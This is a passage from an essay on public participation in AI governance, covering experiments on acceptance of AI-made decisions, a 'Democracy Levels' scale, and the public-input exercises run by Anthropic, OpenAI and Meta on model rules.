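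Support may be growing, but the evidence is weak. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of people who agreed that AI could decide better rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. With about 1,000 people in each round, a change of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

The project acknowledges that its participants aren't a cross-section of the world. It recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of those in the ninth round were under 35. In the 2021 survey, Europeans aged 25 to 34 were the keenest on an algorithm in parliament and most people over 55 opposed it, so a young sample probably makes the public look more enthusiastic than it is. Occupation may matter too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public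 attitudes, describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries. In that survey, 47% of business and government executives, the people most likely to buy such systems, were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers, who are among those the decisions would affect.

### Changing who decides

In a survey, each person imagines a different AI system. An experiment can reduce this variation by giving randomly assigned groups the same account of a decision and changing only who makes it.

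In 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 German participants to rate a decision on the European Union's annual budget, using five-point scales. All participants saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians had decided on the budget, another that an AI system had, and a third that an AI system had proposed it and politicians had passed it.

The AI acting alone did worst. It scored about half a point lower than the politicians on citizens' influence over the decision, and about a third of a point lower on both the fairness of the process and participants' acceptance of the result. The budget was the same in both cases, so its contents can't explain the difference. The AI also didn't benefit from discontent with the EU. The politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence, and participants thought they would have even less influence under an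 AI.

Most of the difference disappeared when the AI proposed and politicians decided. This arrangement scored about a quarter of a point below politicians alone on citizens' influence, but the experiment found no clear difference in fairness or acceptance. For the regional health budget, this suggests residents might accept an AI's proposal if their elected representatives had to approve it.

Lünich, Roth and Starke tested a similar arrangement on a more local dispute, the choice of sites for wind turbines. They recruited 1,205 people, with quotas to match the German population by age, gender and education. Possible sites were proposed either by a citizens' council or by an AI system whose data included how far local people accepted wind power. A regional authority made the final decision in both versions. The citizens' council scored slightly higher on citizens' influence, but the two versions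 did not detectably differ in fairness, in whether people expected the process to achieve its goals, or in acceptance of the decision.

Replacing the council with software made little difference, which may seem discouraging for supporters of mini-publics, but participants may hardly have noticed the replacement. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the part technology played at about 3.6 in the AI version and 3.2 in the council version. They rated the part played by politicians, residents and other interest groups at about 3.6 and 3.9 respectively. Participants also read only a 250-word description of the council, which is a poor substitute for having neighbours who sat on it.

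The researchers also tested whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to accept help from AI or more anxious to have humans in charge. They presented energy as a matter of national security, quoting Germany's economics minister on energy as a weapon, and found no clear effect either way. The experiment took place in the summer after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many participants already saw a security threat, so the quotation was less likely to change their minds.

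Other experiments on combining humans and AI have had mixed results. Lünich and colleagues cite one by Nagtegaal in which people thought a combination fairer than either alone for complex decisions, and one by Newman and colleagues in which people preferred humans alone. They also cite a concern from Haesevoets and colleagues that AI seems undemocratic when people see it as displacing elected officials. That fits the EU results, where acceptance fell only when politicians had no part in the decision.

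### Imagined systems and real ones

All these participants judged systems they had only read about, usually briefly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a British experiment with 1,201 people, the median participant finished the survey in six and a half minutes. A claimant who has waited three months for a decision may react very differently, and it is hard to predict whether she would be more accepting or less. She might object to automated decisions in principle but welcome one that arrives overnight, or she might tell a researcher that AI is fine but change her mind when it cuts off her income.

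Real systems also make mistakes that people hear about. Lünich and colleagues cite a study by Waldman and Martin in which human mistakes damaged the perceived legitimacy of decisions more than algorithmic mistakes did. But they also cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it choose badly. A government can't tell from these findings how the public would react to an algorithm's first serious error.

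Descriptions also leave out how well an arrangement works. Participants who read that politicians approved the AI's budget probably assumed that the politicians had looked at it. If they learned that their representatives signed each proposal after five minutes, as the referees in Nevada might, they could see the budget as the AI's decision. The EU experiment is from 2019 and the wind experiment from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. People who now use one every day may be more comfortable with AI in government, or more aware of its faults.

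### Losing a vote

Acceptance matters most among people who didn't get what they wanted. When they still regard the decision as legitimate, political scientists call it losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase losers' consent by letting the losers hear from the other side. Their participants took part in a procedure, while those in the German experiments read about one.

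The study's participants were 181 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific and balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Later, everyone voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones.

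About half the participants, including some who had done the interview, then saw a map of interviewees. Each interviewee appeared as a figure, placed further right the stronger a language model's prediction that they would support the proposal, and higher the more their experiences related to it. The model put people on the correct side of an issue about 82% of the time. These participants had to open the profiles of an opponent, a supporter and someone in between, where they could read about each person's life and hear parts of the interview in their own voice. They also guessed how each one would vote. The other participants went straight from their vote to the result.

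Fulay and colleagues arranged for every participant to lose every vote, because people look hardest at a procedure when it goes against them. They chose which profiles to show on the map so that it would match the result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters.

Fulay and colleagues found that, among people who hadn't done the interview, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to above about 76% of it. It raised their understanding of how the group had reached the decision by 0.77 standard deviations. People who saw the map also thought others were more rational and more worthy of respect.

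The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. Fulay and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals, and the more usual 95% interval would just include zero. This result matters most for compliance, but no one had to comply with the decision because the proposals were never going to become law.

The map didn't change people's minds about the policies. Some participants said that their views had shifted, but support for the proposals and confidence in their opinions stayed about the same. They didn't become more curious about the other participants or more eager to talk to them. One said that hearing about people's backgrounds explained their opinions, "but I still disagree", which is as much as losers' consent requires.

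The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took losing harder. If so, a government that asks residents for an hour of their time and then decides against them may get less goodwill than it expects. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so a larger study is needed to confirm this.

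The comparison also favours the map, because the people who didn't see it got almost no information. Some of them said they wanted to know how others had voted and why. A plain table of votes with a paragraph of reasons might have helped nearly as much, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the voices from the effect of seeing any explanation. It also didn't test whether people would accept decisions made by an AI, since participants saw each result as a majority vote. In follow-up interviews, they were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but didn't want it to make the final decision.

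Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real. One dropped the idea after hearing their own voice among the profiles, which proved that the people were genuine. But the researchers had selected those people to produce a predetermined result. The map still made participants trust that result more, and a government or company could use the same method to pass off its own choice as the public's.

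## How much power public input has had

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI should behave, and each company remained free to ignore the answers. One way to tell whether a company is passing off its own choice as the public's is to ask what it would have had to do if the public had disagreed.

### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out a scale, the Democracy Levels, for comparing such exercises by how much power passes from a company or government to a democratic process. The scale is inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much control passes from the driver to the car. The paper's example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

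| Level | What the company hands over | What this means for rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff write the rules. |
| L1 | A chance to advise | A panel makes recommendations, and staff decide what to do with them. |
| L2 | The drafting | A panel writes the rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them in a way it laid down beforehand. |
| L3 | The final decision | The panel's rules take effect unless an agreed procedure finds that nobody could carry them out. |
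| L4 | The power to start the process | A new panel meets automatically, for instance before each release of a powerful model. |
| L5 | Control of the process itself | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when panels meet and how they work. |

An exercise's place on the scale depends on who could start it, who wrote the final text and who could refuse it. A company that picks the question, invites 1,000 people and interprets their replies is at L1, however carefully it listens. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can hand over power for a limited time, for example by promising to follow a panel's rules for two years.

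The level measures only how much power a process has. To help judge whether the process should have that power, the framework also covers whether participants represent the population, understand the question and have time to think, and whether outsiders monitor the process. Giving a badly run process the final decision could be worse than giving it no power at all.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, so they count as L4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. The board's opinions on wider policy are only advice, so they count as L1.

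### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the exercise that gave the public the most say over the wording of a model's rules. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals on the online platform Polis (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

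The organisers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as asking the AI to report crimes. They scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two opinion groups that Polis had found. They then kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement would get with about 85% approval in both groups. A statement with 95% approval in one group and 75% in the other would have scored 0.71 and been left out.

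A rule like this fills a constitution with statements that hardly anyone disputes. Among the statements that failed, one put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. A developer most needs public authority for choices like this, but the exercise left the choice between the two to Anthropic.

The public's constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half the ideas in the two overlapped. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) took this as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley is. But the researchers measured the overlap by labelling the principles by hand, and an idea missing from one constitution was not necessarily rejected by the people who wrote it. The public put more weight on objectivity, answers that are easy to understand and the needs of disabled people, all of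 which Anthropic's staff may well have agreed with.

### What it did to the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, so any systematic difference between them should come from the constitutions. The models did almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question about people didn't give enough information for an answer. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and disability. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account from 2023, calls this difference "clear but small".

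A less expected result was that the public's model matched every political group's answers to opinion surveys slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. It more often declined to answer, probably because its constitution called for impartiality. But when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. A model that follows the public's rules won't necessarily match the public's opinions, and these participants had asked for one that didn't express opinions of its own.

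The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same requests, some of which had nothing to do with the principles the public had added. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, and it could have made the public's influence look smaller.

Other engineering choices mattered too. Early versions of the models answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful responses, until the researchers gave harmlessness less weight in training. Participants did not vote on that weight, although it affected how the models responded to every user.

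*Democratic AI is Possible* places the exercise at L1. Anthropic used the full public constitution only for a research model, though it later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the statements and what criteria it would use to accept or reject them. It would have reached L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

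L1 may have been the right level for this process, since few people would want a process like this to bind users in every country. Participants cast a few dozen votes each and didn't discuss the issues with one another. The organisers had also screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or talked about it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials had submitted confused statements.

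### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by funding ten projects in 2023 on democratic ways to govern AI, according to *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) by Ovadya, who advised the programme. OODA Loop reported that the company then set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for "encoding" public input into its products. The grants gave the public no decision to make. They produced prototypes, and OpenAI could choose which to use, so the programme is barely above L0 on the Democracy Levels.

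In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. When it released a later version, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input and had begun pilot studies.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the results of a larger exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person was given 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't vote on the Spec or comment on it directly.

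OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret for two reasons, both of which OpenAI mentions. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may have had little to do with the Spec. Another model might also read the same Spec differently.

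The company used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they would increase agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted the changes. The second method was slower but caught things the automated one missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicide.

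Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. They considered dangers that participants might not have thought of, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a massive scale. This review was sensible, since a person judging one political message has no reason to consider the effect of a million. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, so participants had no chance to correct a misunderstanding or answer the reasons for a rejection.

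OpenAI's exercise was also L1. Participants could only react to examples the company had chosen, but their reactions led to changes in the document that guides its main models. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Americans could write any rule they liked, but almost none of their text reached a product.

### Meta's forums and Taiwan's assemblies

Meta's Community Forums, run with Stanford University, were closer to deliberative polls than to surveys. Ovadya describes one that brought together a representative group from 32 countries, working in 19 languages, to advise on conflicts between privacy and security. He calls it a valuable first step but "far from perfect", including in how democratic it was.

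*Democratic AI is Possible* rates the later forums, which dealt with AI, at L1 because they inform Meta's policies and product decisions but don't determine them. Two of the paper's contributors worked at Meta, so the low rating probably doesn't reflect hostility to the company.

Meta's Oversight Board, which doesn't represent the public, can bind the company, but the forums that are meant to represent the public can't. Meta could give a forum's conclusions on a few questions the same force as the board's rulings. The board shows that a technology company can choose to accept binding decisions from outside its management.

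Taiwan's case began with a government instead of a company. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project had created "alignment assemblies" to find out how people's collective views could influence AI. According to a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government site, the organisers shared an assembly's findings with leading AI developers and encouraged them to discuss the matter further. For the next assembly, held in June with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans used a website to rank competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness, and their answers set the agenda for an online discussion.

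The developers were free to adopt or ignore the assemblies' findings, so the assemblies had no more formal power than the companies' own exercises. But Taiwan's legislature, unlike a company, could take advice it thought good and make it law for any chatbot sold in Taiwan. That power goes unused if the findings are only passed to the developers.

### Who writes the rules in 2026

OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec and approve changes to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments gives final approval. Dozens of employees have contributed text. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes.

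OpenAI also gives a good reason for having such a document. Even a very intelligent model can't work out the right compromise between conflicting values from a goal like "be helpful and safe", so people need written rules they can debate. It therefore matters who settles disagreements about those rules. If users and employees disagree about a rule, the employees' view prevails, and users can't override the rules at the top of OpenAI's hierarchy.

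In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January, Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) thank colleagues and external reviewers, and list several Claude models among the contributors. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. In the copy on its website, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and expects to revise it in important ways.

Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, said, speaking for himself, that publication lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended, respond to it and make a better choice between AI systems (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). These are real advantages over a secret document. People can complain or leave, as a customer or critic can, but they don't get a vote on what the document says.

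Anthropic has been asking for more outside advice, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In October, Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* described months of such consultations on how to teach Claude to behave morally. These discussions did not give other people an equal chance to take part, because Anthropic organised them and the participants were there for their learning or their standing in a tradition. A theologian may, however, have thought much harder about forgiveness than a randomly chosen citizen has.

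Lawfare has asked whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have "meaningful authority" to amend it. Anthropic seems to regard the wider question as open. When it introduced its new research institute, it asked "how will society help companies determine what the appropriate values are?" In that wording, companies decide on the values with society's help.

Selling shares to the public won't give the public control of Anthropic. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's plans for going public, filed in October 2026, give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters. An independent trust will choose most of the board. Both arrangements are meant to protect the company's mission from investors, and they may do that well. But the public doesn't elect the founders or the trustees, and people who buy shares will have limited power over them.

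Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that commit to balancing the public good against shareholders' interests. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* in November say Anthropic will have wide leeway to decide how to measure how well it does this.

No AI developer is known to have promised, before a public process began, to adopt whatever rules for its models the process produced.

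### Early steps or a substitute for power

Advocates see this record as a start. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that companies, organisers and the public all need practice, and that doing too much at once can backfire. It recommends comparing companies with their own past practice rather than with an ideal. By that standard there has been progress. In 2022 hardly anyone outside these companies had any say in how a chatbot should behave, and by 2025 about 1,000 people in 19 countries had contributed to changes in one company's rules.

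By running the exercises, the organisers also discovered things they couldn't have learned by planning: people need example statements to get started, a constitution needs training requests that match it, and an automated summary can miss a hint of suicide. These lessons would help anyone who later ran a binding process.

So far, developers have stayed on the first rung of the ladder. In 2023, Ovadya imagined companies such as OpenAI or Google holding a representative deliberation every three months and updating their AI constitutions to match. Three years later, there is no sign of such a schedule. Anthropic's exercise had about 1,000 participants, and so did OpenAI's two years afterwards, although far more people were using chatbots by then.

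Critics think the exercises may even make a transfer of power less likely, because a company that has consulted people can look democratic without giving up any power. Farrell similarly complained that mini-publics give companies cheap advice on awkward questions and leave profits and releases off the agenda. None of the exercises described here let the public decide whether to release a model.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes the criticism with a graver example. By several accounts, the American military was still using Claude to help identify targets during its strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the government had banned it, because the model was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The article credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but argues that legislatures,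 treaties and democratic publics should decide the use of AI in choosing bombing targets, rather than leaving it to depend on the courage of one chief executive.

This argument is persuasive about war, but it counts against some of the advocates' proposals as well as against the companies. Claude's constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Even a constitution that the public had written and voted on might therefore not have applied to a military system. For that decision, people would need a law, or a process with power over governments as well as companies.

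In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing a question that suits it, but no one would be obliged to carry out the assembly's conclusions unless governments or companies had agreed to that first.

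### A promise that could cost something

The two readings predict different behaviour when the public wants something that a company doesn't. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test of Anthropic's public mission will come when the public benefit is costly. Public input can be tested the same way, by seeing whether a company follows it when doing so is against its interests.

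The share of recommendations that a company adopts is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations, and the company already planned to do 14 of them. If it accepts those 14 and two of the other six, it can announce that it adopted 80% of the public's proposals. But the public changed the company's plans on only two of the six recommendations that required a change, and those may have been the two easiest to adopt.

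A company would be more convincing if it committed itself before it knew the public's answer. It would publish the question, let an independent body choose the participants, and explain how their conclusions would be written into the model's rules. It would also list the only grounds on which it could refuse those conclusions, such as illegality or technical impossibility, and let someone outside the company judge whether the grounds applied. This arrangement would be L2, or L3 if the company had no veto.

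A company's promise to follow a public vote could still be worthless, depending on the details. The company would risk very little if the vote were binding only when 30% of its users took part, or if the public could choose only between two tones of voice. A binding vote on when a chatbot may criticise a politician, or on which tests a model must pass before its release, would show much more willingness to share power.

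Some people would object that it is too soon to give the public this kind of power. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that the document is at best a second draft and that Anthropic shouldn't yet make it difficult to amend. But a company can give the public a say in amendments without making them difficult. It could let a panel rewrite one section every six months, which would make the rules easier to change than many national laws. It could also start with a two-year commitment on a single subject and let it lapse if the results were bad.

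Developers seem able to bind themselves. Anthropic has written a detailed division of power between founders, trustees and shareholders into its legal structure, and OpenAI has published red lines for its own conduct, including a promise not to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective through hidden instructions. A commitment to a public panel could take either form. The legal form would be stronger, because a company can quickly edit a web page.

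Even if a panel's decision bound the company, the model might not follow it, because training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026 it released a set of tests that check its models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. If a panel's rule went into the Spec with its own tests, and outsiders could run them, the panel's members could find out whether the model was following the rule.
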